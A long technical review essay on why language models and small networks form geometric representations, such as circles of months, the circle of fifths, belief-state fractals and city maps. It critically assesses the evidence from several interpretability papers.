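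The first experiment is easier than it sounds because the researchers used the calendar order to choose the seasonal words from which they then recovered it. They ranked the vocabulary by how strongly each word's association with the months follows a yearly cycle. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly, and the experiment with the full vocabulary involved no selection.

The main edit also leaves indirect links between months in place. A sentence such as "The ski resort opens in December and closes in April" no longer links December to April directly, but it still links each of them to "ski". The paper's abstract gives a different example of such a perturbation, removing all sentences that mention two months. That would be a stricter test than zeroing the entries, because it would also remove the indirect links these sentences create.

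### Why a small edit cannot remove a shared pattern

An invented example shows how the deleted values come back. Take two winter months, two summer months and some other seasonal words, half of them wintry and half summery. Let M* be 1 for any two words of the same season and −1 for words of opposite seasons. A single pattern, +1 for winter and −1 for summer, describes the whole table, and its eigenvalue equals the total number of words. Now set all 16 entries among the four months to zero and compute the best one-dimensional vectors:

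| Other seasonal words | Seasonal eigenvalue before the edit | Inner product of two winter months after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 24 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 104 | 0.93 |

The edited table has a zero for the two winter months, but the vectors give them a positive inner product, which approaches the original value of 1 as the number of other words grows. Reproducing the zeros would require a second pattern, with a negative eigenvalue, which one-dimensional vectors leave out.

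Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a hidden time of year t, and each word i has a season t_i around which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is a symmetric bump that averages zero over the year. Given t, words occur independently. This closely resembles the generated months, with the whole seasonal vocabulary in place of twelve bits. Averaging over t makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the distance between their seasons, so the symmetry that the earlier derivation assumed now follows from the model.

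With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves and the gaps between different waves grow in proportion to N. The edit stays the same size for any N. It changes each entry in a 12-by-12 block by at most 2, so it can shift any eigenvalue by at most 24. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the edit can rotate an eigenvector by an angle of at most about the edit's size divided by the gap to the other eigenvalues. This angle shrinks to zero as N grows, so the leading eigenvectors barely change when N is large.

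The proof assumes a fixed number of dimensions and an unlimited number of seasonal words. In Wikipedia, patterns for geography, sports or grammar could have eigenvalues close to the seasonal ones, which would narrow the gaps between eigenvalues. The researchers also analyzed a model in which words have a season and also yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural. In that model the seasonal waves remain separate eigenvectors, but only because the attributes are independent of the season by construction. The experiment on real statistics is therefore better evidence of robustness than the theorem.

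The same reasoning applies to analogies. Earlier researchers had found that vector arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen still works after every sentence containing both words of a pair is removed. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) traces such analogies to yes-or-no attributes that many words share.

The circle survives the deletion, so correlations among the months aren't necessary to produce it, though they are sufficient, as PCA on the twelve month bits in BOWS showed. The months' correlations with each other and with other words both reflect the same seasonal variation, which affects much of the vocabulary. Predicting the geometry of a small group of words therefore requires looking at statistics beyond that group. In BOWS too, the circle might remain after the correlations among the months are removed, since words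 such as "summer" and "Christmas" also occur with particular months.

### Language models and the word "May"

Karkada and colleagues compared word vectors with a language model by giving Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recording the residual stream at the last token. The months formed a circle, the years formed an open curve, and the strongest patterns across the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly over the map. The word vectors showed much the same patterns.

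The theory relies on a table of word pairs, which cannot describe how Gemma uses context to represent the month "May". As in text8, the verb "may" distorts the word vector for the month, so the researchers left "May" out when they computed the principal components for the main comparison. In Gemma, the distortion depended on the prompt. When the prompt was only a month's name, "May" was out of place in every layer. With the full sentence as context, the distortion faded over successive layers and the arrangement of the months became increasingly circular.

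Other patterns in Gemma's geometry reflect tokenization rather than time or place. The model splits a year into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations. For the states, the strongest pattern separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The researchers omitted this pattern from the comparison.

The agreement is still striking, because Gemma was trained to predict the next token, not to match a co-occurrence table. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. But they edited the statistics only for word vectors, so their evidence for Gemma is only a resemblance. Showing that the cause is the same would require training a language model on edited text. Networks can also form circles because a computation requires them, even when the data contain no such correlations.

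### Chords and stars

The argument about waves requires only that shifting every month by the same amount leaves the statistics unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends it to other symmetries. If some set of rearrangements leaves M* unchanged, group theory gives a list of basic patterns that replace the sine and cosine waves, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is.

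They first repeated the analysis of the months on text8. Perfect symmetry requires equal eigenvalues within each pair, but the measured values were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first wave and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, so the symmetry is only approximate. Still, the cosine between predicted and actual positions in these four dimensions was 0.96, and it fell to 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the month names.

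The musical example uses Bach's 371 chorales, which yield about 24,000 chords. The analysis covers the 24 major and minor triads and counts two chords as occurring together if they are at most three positions apart. Two symmetries come from music theory. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion mirrors the scale, which exchanges major and minor chords. Together they reduce the 300 separate entries of the co-occurrence table to 19 distinct values, which account for 82% of its variance. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

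The theory predicts that the major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles. In the strongest pair of dimensions, the predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.40 for relabeled chords. The leading wave is the fifth rather than the slowest, so each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A step of seven semitones, which musicians call a fifth, therefore moves it only 30 degrees around the circle. The result is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of which keys are closely related.

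The cosine of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers estimated the 19 values from the same table whose geometry they then predicted. In a more informative test on held-out chorales, the symmetric model predicted the geometry with a cosine of 0.89 after learning from only 12 chorales, while the unrestricted table needed about 50 to do as well. The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91.

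The third example starts from other researchers' finding that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which objects are close together in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the basic patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three simplest ones give an object's position on the sphere, and the theory predicts weaker, more complex ones in further dimensions. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the cosine with the predicted positions was 0.92 for the simplest patterns (0.12 with shuffled objects) and 0.73 for the next group (0.17 when shuffled). Five of the seven models tested showed the predicted order of patterns. Mixtral was borderline, and GPT-OSS-120B showed little of the structure.

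Storan and colleagues didn't have Mistral's training data, so they looked for the same statistics in public-domain astronomy books. They picked the four of 24 books in which M* rose significantly with closeness in the sky. These guides contain 131,000 tokens and gave a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. In text8, which is 130 times as large, the correlation between M* and closeness was 0.01.

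Choosing books by the relationship under study inflates the cosine. This selection probably doesn't explain the relationship itself, because about one book in 24 would pass the test by chance and all four passed with a probability of about 0.01 or less. Simulations suggest that matching Mistral's precision would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind, or 4 to 8 million tokens, which a large training set could easily contain. But it is only a guess that such guides shaped the model, and the prompts were about positions in the sky, so the sphere may partly reflect the prompts.

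### Branches instead of distances

Months, years and places vary continuously, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as "bird" as a kind of "animal". Two members of the same team, Nava and Wyart, study this case in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They measure the distance between concepts along the branches of WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of others. On average, M* falls roughly exponentially with this distance.

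In one of their examples, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Each branch counts as a distance of 1, so "bird" and "fish" are 2 apart, and "bird" and "tree" are 4 apart. The fitted value of M* at distance r is 1.967·e^(−1.235r). This gives an eigenvalue of 2.7 for the pattern that separates plants from animals, and 1.8 for each of the patterns that separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The broader division is stronger because closely related words get the same sign, which is also why the slowest wave is strongest around the year. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for every regular binary tree if M* is positive and declines with distance.

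They tested the prediction on word vectors and on Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. In trees with three levels of branching, both matched the predicted patterns much better than shuffled words did. The theory also reproduces an earlier finding about language models, that the difference between the vectors for a specific concept and its parent is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Other researchers had explained this by its function, which is to let a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting whether the text is about an animal.

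Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization may be useful for function but that function doesn't drive it. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, because they didn't test whether function also contributes to it in a trained model. They also excluded words that have several meanings among the candidate concepts, so their theory, like the one for months, doesn't cover how a model uses context to tell those meanings apart.

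## Transformers trained on controlled sequences

Unlike the geometry of word vectors, the geometry of a transformer's features can depend on the context and on what the network has to predict. Several groups have trained small transformers on sequences with known structure to see which shapes appear and what produces them.

### A transformer that lists the words so far

Prieto and colleagues extended BOWS to a transformer trained on WikiText-103, with a vocabulary of 16,000 words and non-overlapping windows of 512 words. At each position, the network is trained to output the set of words that have appeared in the window so far. After "the album was made", the target is 1 for those four words and 0 for the other 15,996. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each word as a separate yes-or-no prediction.

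The paper calls this network a two-layer transformer but describes a single block, with eight attention heads (which copy information from earlier positions) followed by a feed-forward network. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so there are about 21 words per dimension. This ratio is between those of the BOWS autoencoders with 200 and 800 dimensions.

UMAP and PCA plots again show the clusters and the circle of months, so these shapes don't require the network to receive the whole passage as one binary vector.

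This is weak evidence about language models, though, because the task is still reconstruction. If attention gives equal weight to all earlier words, the residual stream holds roughly the average of their vectors. The output layer then takes the inner product of this average with each word's vector, which is almost the autoencoder's calculation WᵀWf. The network also uses the same vectors for input and output, so the two plots show the same weights and count as one finding. Neither plot shows the residual stream itself, although Prieto and colleagues describe the structures as appearing there.

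The experiment used only one weight decay setting, so it can't show whether the shapes depend on weight decay. It also gave no numerical score for the clusters or the circle. A more direct test would train the same network on the same text to predict the next word, with separate input and output vectors.

### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what a network must keep track of to predict future tokens as well as possible. They chose data for which they could calculate the answer.

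The data come from hidden Markov models. Each model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a visible token at each step. The main example, Mess3, has three states, each with its own token (A, B or C). At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

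An ideal observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best such an observer can do is assign a probability to each state. These three probabilities are the belief state, written as a row vector η. When a token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where the entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. The denominator adds up the entries of ηT^(x), so the new probabilities sum to 1.

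Before any token arrives, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second token is B, the update runs as follows:

| State | Belief after A | After a possible move | Times the probability of emitting B | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.773 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

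The fourth column adds up to 0.163, the probability of seeing B after A, and dividing each entry by this sum gives the last column. Seeing B and then A would swap the probabilities of states A and B, even though both sequences have the same bag of words.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near that token's corner. The next token does the same to the copy, so longer contexts produce copies within copies. Plotting the belief states for all contexts therefore gives a fractal.

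### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next Mess3 token. The model had one attention head per layer, 64 dimensions and a context window of ten tokens. There are 88,572 possible sequences of one to ten tokens. They recorded the activations after the last layer and used linear regression to map the 64 activations to the three belief probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004.

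A regression with many inputs can find patterns that aren't really there, so they ran three controls:

- They repeated the analysis at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with similar errors.
- They shuffled the belief states among the contexts. The regression then mapped every context to the center of the triangle.

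These controls make it very unlikely that the regression created the fractal. However, the network's output already contains much of the fractal's structure. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. The correct next-token probabilities, which the network has to compute anyway, therefore determine the belief state exactly.

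The experiment adds the finding that the belief state can be read out linearly. The output layer works with logarithms of probabilities, which would give a distorted picture. Scaling the logarithms to put the corners of the triangle in the right place would leave the midpoints of its sides about 42% too far from the center. Running the same regression on the log-probabilities alone would show how much of the fit comes from the output.

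A second process, called RRXOR, separates beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. Distances between the trained network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was trained only to predict the next token, but it kept information that matters only for later ones. This makes sense because training also scores the predictions at later positions, which can use what earlier positions computed.

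The RRXOR result has two caveats. No single layer contained the geometry, so Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all layers, which gives the regression at least 256 inputs for at most 2,046 contexts. They also report the cross-validation and shuffling controls only for Mess3. Another researcher had built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear geometry isn't necessary for the task but seems to be something that training tends to produce.

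### Five hidden processes at once

The 2024 paper suggested that a network with minimal loss needs as many dimensions as the data's smallest generator has states. This would be infeasible for language, which has an enormous number of hidden states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) revised this conclusion by using several hidden processes in parallel to generate the data.

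One dataset combines three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walks, whose belief states are points in a disc. Each process emits a sub-token at every step, and each combination of five sub-tokens is encoded as a single token, numbered from 0 to 431. The transformer receives only these numbers, so nothing in its input indicates that token 347, for example, consists of five parts.

A network could represent this data by tracking either one joint belief over all combinations of hidden states, which needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs with two dimensions each, for a total of 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain all the information in the joint belief, because the joint belief is their product.

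The trained network used roughly the smaller number of dimensions. Capturing 95% of the variance in its activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 by the end, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint representation, gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, to find the dimensions each process used. The separate counts added up to 14, but all five processes together used only 12 dimensions, so the five subspaces were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular.

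The same happened when the processes formed a chain in which each one depended on the outputs of earlier ones. Every token still reveals all five sub-tokens, so an observer who takes the known outputs into account can update the five beliefs separately.

In a harder version, the researchers replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine. If a token is very unlikely under the first process, it is probably noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four. The beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed close to that, and with more noise they later spread into more dimensions, which improved the predictions.

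Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separating the world into parts, even at some cost in accuracy. The results fit this conclusion, but I think the output layer explains part of them. For independent processes, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five sub-tokens. A transformer's output layer adds up contributions to log-probabilities, so it can easily combine five separate beliefs. The possible sums vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk, which is close to the number of dimensions the network used.

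The early phase in the noisy data may also reflect the usual order of learning. The simplified word2vec model learned the strongest patterns first, and the separate beliefs here are probably stronger patterns than the correlations between them. The 95% threshold could also exclude correlations that the network stores in directions with little variance.

Shai and colleagues also argue that their results contradict an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that all concepts would be perpendicular if the network had enough dimensions. Their evidence is that contexts with similar predictions have similar activations. However, the similarity between activations does not determine the angles between feature directions. Suppose the features are the three state probabilities of one Mess3 process. These always add up to 1, so adding the same vector to all three feature directions only shifts every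 activation by that vector. The variation in the activations is therefore compatible with perpendicular directions and with many other arrangements.

### Semantic structure that fades

In these experiments, the geometry reflects differences in what is likely to come next. *Structure Before Collapse* examines data where that explanation does not apply, because each context has exactly one correct continuation and related contexts have different continuations.

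The motivation is neural collapse, a result about classifiers. When a classifier trains for a long time on balanced data with one correct label per input, its final-layer vectors for inputs with the same label converge to a single point, and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. The vector for a picture of a car is then no closer to the vector for a truck than to the vector for a dog. Long contexts in a language model's training data almost never repeat, so each has only one observed continuation, much as each classifier input has one label. Language models clearly represent similarities between contexts, although the theory would imply that they don't.

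The simplest of the paper's three artificial languages combines two colors and four shapes into eight labels. A typical input is "768 DARK_RED SMALL_CIRCLE", and the correct output is RED_CIRCLE. The number occurs in only one of the 800 inputs. Each color and shape has three variants, so the network has to learn that DARK_RED and LIGHT_RED are variants of the same color. The loss covers only the output label. RED_CIRCLE shares its color with three other labels, its shape with one, and neither with the other three.

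The researchers compared the Gram matrix of the final-layer activations with two predictions, one based on how many attributes two inputs share and the other on whether they have the same label. After about 30 passes through the data, the activations followed the shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some networks. By 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened, and in the larger networks the labels were nearly equally spaced.

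The two predictions overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. A fully collapsed network would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the number of shared attributes. The comparison was therefore repeated using only pairs of inputs with different labels, and the correlation again rose early and fell later.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, simple sentences lack their final object, whose category depends on those of the subject and verb. The same rise and fall occurred, although some differences in similarity remained at the end, probably because some categories were much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a tree structure, which determines which earlier word the missing word's category depends on. Here the semantic structure peaked later and never quite disappeared, especially in networks with 8 or 16 dimensions.

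Having too few dimensions explains some of this persistence. This language has 16 labels, and spacing 16 points equally requires 15 dimensions, so a network with 8 dimensions can't collapse completely. A network with 16 dimensions could, so the number of dimensions isn't the only reason.

To explain the early phase, the paper uses a much simpler model that adds up the vectors of the input tokens, rescales the sum to length 1 and compares it with a vector for each label. Each training step adjusts the vectors of the tokens in an input. The number 768 occurs once, so only one input affects its vector, but every red input affects the vector for red. With m inputs per label, the first training step changes the representations in proportion to

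W(I + m BᵀB)

where W contains the label vectors, I is the identity matrix and each entry of BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. For m = 100, the step moves a RED_CIRCLE input toward its own label with a weight of 201, of which its number contributes only 1. But it also moves the input toward every label that shares one attribute, such as RED_SQUARE, with a weight of 100. Inputs that share attributes therefore start out similar.

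Later training removes the similarity. Because each input has its own number, the network can adjust that number's vector until the input points exactly at its label, and the loss is lowest when every input does so. Without the rescaling to length 1, the semantic structure would remain even at the end of training.

The proofs cover only the first training step and the final minimum. They assume that the label vectors are fixed and equally spaced and that training reaches the minimum. In simulations where the label vectors were also trained, the simple model went through the same two phases.

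These results suggest a third explanation for clusters in language models, besides features occurring together and features having similar effects on the output. Contexts may cluster because they contain the same tokens, or tokens that play similar roles, and training on one context also changes the representations of the others. Language models usually see each text only once or a few times, compared with 10,000 times here, so they may never leave the early phase. The paper does not establish what would happen with fresh data. Language models are also trained to predict what follows short contexts, which do repeat with different continuations, and this could maintain similarities between contexts.

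### Editing a fact on a ring

Another way to study geometry is to change a trained network and see what stops working. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using invented facts about 2,048 entities. They arranged all the entities in a ring three times, each time in a different random order. A relation names a ring, a direction and a distance from one to four places, such as "two places clockwise on ring I". This gives 24 relations. The training sequences alternate between entities and relations so that each step states one of the invented facts.

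A two-layer transformer with only 24 dimensions recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways missing from the training data, so it had not simply memorized the sequences.

The network's activations formed a ring in the correct order at the relation token, but not at the entity token before it. This makes sense because every entity has a place on three unrelated rings, and only the relation determines which one matters. A fixed vector for each word couldn't change with the relation.

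Nearby entities occur together in the training sequences, and the task also requires knowing their order. Either could be enough to produce the ring, so the data don't show why it forms.

The researchers then edited single facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix so that the network gives a new answer to a chosen question. Each edit replaced the correct answer with an entity one to four places away on the same ring. To measure distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of entity representations before and after the edit.

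| Distance of the new answer from the correct one | Change in recall, in percentage points | Distortion, relative to a one-place edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 places | −67.0 | 12.2 |
| 3 places | −77.1 | 14.6 |
| 4 places | −77.9 | 15.5 |

These recall figures are for the ring containing the edited fact, but recall fell by almost the same amounts on the other rings. Even correcting a fact the network had learned wrongly lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Among these corrections, distortion and lost accuracy were closely correlated (r² = 0.905). Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering. They argue that editing harms a network because it damages the geometry that many facts share, though they note that they have not formally proved this.

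Distance along the ring doesn't quite explain why distortion jumps between moves of one place and two, since both are tiny on a ring of 2,048 entities. With three newer editing methods, distortion also jumped at two places but then stayed roughly level. A simpler possibility is that some edits need a larger change to the weights, which damages both the geometry and the recall. Random weight changes of the same size would be a useful comparison. The distortion measure also counts uniform stretching, which would leave the shape of the ring intact.

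The effect also appeared in pretrained language models. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT, which makes many edits at once, to edit false answers into Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct for questions such as which month comes eight months after January. They made 36 edits for each of three distances between the false answer and the correct month. As the distance grew, the model's ring of months became more distorted, and its score on a general reasoning benchmark fell. Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, gave similar results.

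This is a less demanding test of shattering than the synthetic one. The edits attached a false fact to every month, so damage to the months' ring is unsurprising. The decline on unrelated reasoning questions is more informative, but the damaged ring may not have caused it.

### Prediction and compression

The networks differ greatly in how much room they have:

| Data | Task | What the network has to represent | Dimensions |
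|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | list the words so far | 16,000 words | 768 |
| Mess3 | predict the next token | a belief state with 2 dimensions | 64 |
| Five processes | predict the next token | beliefs with 10 dimensions, or 242 jointly | 120 or 480 |
| Colors and shapes | predict one label | 8 labels, which need 7 dimensions to be equally spaced | 4 to 64 |
| Three rings | predict the next token | 2,048 entities | 24 |

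The belief-state geometry depends on the prediction task. If the Mess3 network were trained on the BOWS task instead, it would only have to represent which of the three tokens had occurred, which doesn't require a fractal. Compression can't be the cause, since the network had 64 dimensions for a two-dimensional shape and was trained without weight decay. The separate subspaces for the five processes also appeared with 480 dimensions, so they don't require a narrow network either.

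In the experiments with colors and shapes, the early semantic structure comes from learning to predict labels from inputs that share parts. This structure was stronger in wider networks, whereas one would expect the opposite if compression caused it. However, a narrow network can preserve the structure because it has too little room for the labels to spread out.

The clusters and the circle of months in the BOWS transformer are the clearest candidates for an effect of compression. Prieto and colleagues describe only one width for the transformer, so the evidence comes mostly from the autoencoders, whose clusters faded as the autoencoders got wider. We can't tell whether compression caused the rings of entities, because the network had to fit 2,048 entities into 24 dimensions but also needed their order to answer the questions. Training the network with several hundred dimensions would show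 whether the rings still form when it doesn't have to compress.

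## Tasks that produce circles and maps without correlated inputs

Either co-occurrence or the task could explain the rings of entities. In two further experiments, Prieto and colleagues excluded co-occurrence by training small networks on pairs of inputs that have no tendency to occur together.

### Numbers and cities in random pairs

The first task is addition modulo 113. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with layers of neurons and no attention. It looks up a learned vector of 100 numbers (an embedding) for each input, joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through three hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons. It outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

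The second task uses the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. An MLP with one hidden layer receives two of these cities and must choose which of eight compass directions describes the first city's position relative to the second. For example, Seattle is north-west of Denver. The MLP never receives coordinates.

Each pair occurs at most once in the data, so Denver appears with Boulder no more often than with Miami. After training, the number embeddings nevertheless contained circles, and the city embeddings contained a map of the country. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98.

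Random pairing removes correlations between inputs, but in the map task, inputs still correlate with answers. Seattle is north-west of most other cities, and Miami is south-east of most. Applying PCA to a table of how often each city occurs with each answer would probably give a rough map, much as tables of word counts do for months and years. Addition is a stricter control. Over all possible pairs, each first number occurs with each of the 113 answers exactly once, so no table of pairwise counts contains a circle. The circle must come from how the two inputs together determine the answer.

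### Why a circle helps with addition

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. To compute this on a circle, give each number a the angle 30°·a and store the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.866), and 3 becomes (0, 1). The sum then takes three steps:

1. The cosine of the combined angle is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.
2. Its sine is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
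3. Each possible answer c gets the score 0.866 cos(30°·c) + 0.5 sin(30°·c), which equals cos(30°·(13 − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7 scores −1.

The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, because 13 and 1 have the same angle.

With 113 numbers, neighbors on the circle are about 3 degrees apart, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Several circles with the numbers in different orders give a wider margin. On a circle of frequency k, the number a has the angle 360°·ka/113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already reported such circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the possible pairs. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away,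 scores about 2.6.

A cosine and a sine for each frequency make ten directions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these directions in the transformer's neuron activations, the loss fell by half. When they removed these directions instead, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer equal probability.

The transformer memorized its training examples first and learned to handle new pairs only much later. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, it never did. Nanda and colleagues explain that the circular solution needs smaller weights than memorization does. Weight decay therefore favors a circle here too, even though the inputs are uncorrelated.

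The first two steps above multiply cosines and sines, which a ReLU network can't do directly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that uses the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Additional circles help because they place different numbers opposite each other. In a network without attention that added modulo 59, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

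Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with ordinary attention multiply and networks without it use midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They examined trained networks that Zhong's group had published and found the same filled disc of midpoints in both kinds. An MLP that receives the two embeddings concatenated, as in Prieto and colleagues' experiment, instead formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate. The circle in the embeddings therefore doesn't determine how the next layer combines the numbers.

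### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features to explain how these shapes differ from the month circle in BOWS. Let h be the network's activation vector.

- A presence-coding feature is a discrete property, such as "this token is the word cat", that a linear classifier recovers from h with low error. The classifier computes a score ⟨u_k, h⟩ + b_k for each class k and picks the highest.
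- A value-coding feature is a real number v, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear function ⟨u, h⟩ + b approximates with low error.

On this account, presence-coding features form a circle only if correlations and limited capacity push their directions together. Value-coding features can form a circle or a map without either condition. For example, if a network stores latitude and longitude, plotting one against the other gives a map, even if their directions are perpendicular and nothing is in superposition.

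A city is a hard case because it is both an item and a location. Suppose a network stores only the two coordinates of each city. Latitude is then value-coding. The cities are also presence-coding if each one is a class, because linear scores can always pick out the nearest city when u_k is the position of city k and b_k is −‖u_k‖²/2. But if the property is just "is this Denver?", it is not presence-coding, because a linear classifier with two classes has to separate them with a straight line, and no straight line separates Denver from the cities all around it.

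Suppose instead that each city has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. This is the simplest form of presence-coding, yet latitude still meets the definition of a value-coding feature. Multiplying each city's direction by its latitude and adding the results gives a vector u whose dot product with any city's direction is exactly that city's latitude. The same construction works for any numbers assigned to the cities, including random ones.

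A linear readout therefore can't separate the two kinds by itself. Testing the probe on cities it has not seen works better, because perpendicular directions contain no information about a missing city. The R² of 0.98 on such cities is good evidence that the network arranged them by location, but it doesn't show why. A probe fitted to eleven of the months in BOWS might also predict the position of the twelfth, since co-occurrence put the months in calendar order.

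### Removing the coordinates

Prieto and colleagues tested whether the networks use these values by splitting the embedding space into the subspace that encodes them and everything perpendicular to it, then removing one part at a time.

| What remains of the embeddings | Map accuracy | Map loss | Addition accuracy | Addition loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.0001 |
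| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% | 0.29 | 93.99% | 0.16 |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.43% | 6.39 | 3.11% | 11.75 |

The networks kept most of their accuracy after losing over 90% of their embedding dimensions, as long as the subspace that encodes the values remained. For the map, this subspace has two dimensions.

However, keeping only the coordinates made the map loss more than five times as large, so the other dimensions also contribute. They may correct small errors in the probe's directions or encode facts about individual cities that help in borderline cases between north and north-west.

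In the last row, both losses are far higher than those of a uniform guess, which would be 2.08 for eight directions and 4.73 for 113 numbers, so the networks assigned high probability to wrong answers. Removing the subspace therefore both deleted information and gave the later layers inputs unlike any in training. Removing the same number of random dimensions would show how much of the damage is specific to the coordinates. The size of the effect may also depend on whether the removed values were set to zero or to their average, and the paper gives both descriptions in different places.

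### Circles of days and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and examined the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months each formed a circle in calendar order.

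"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" treats a two-dimensional feature as genuine if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. By this standard, latitude and longitude could count as two separate features. When the days of the week are placed on a circle, the cosine and sine of a day's angle can't be independent, because each restricts the other.

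They then gave language models questions such as what month is four months from January:

| | Days correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. Its circles may simply come from co-occurrence, as in word vectors.

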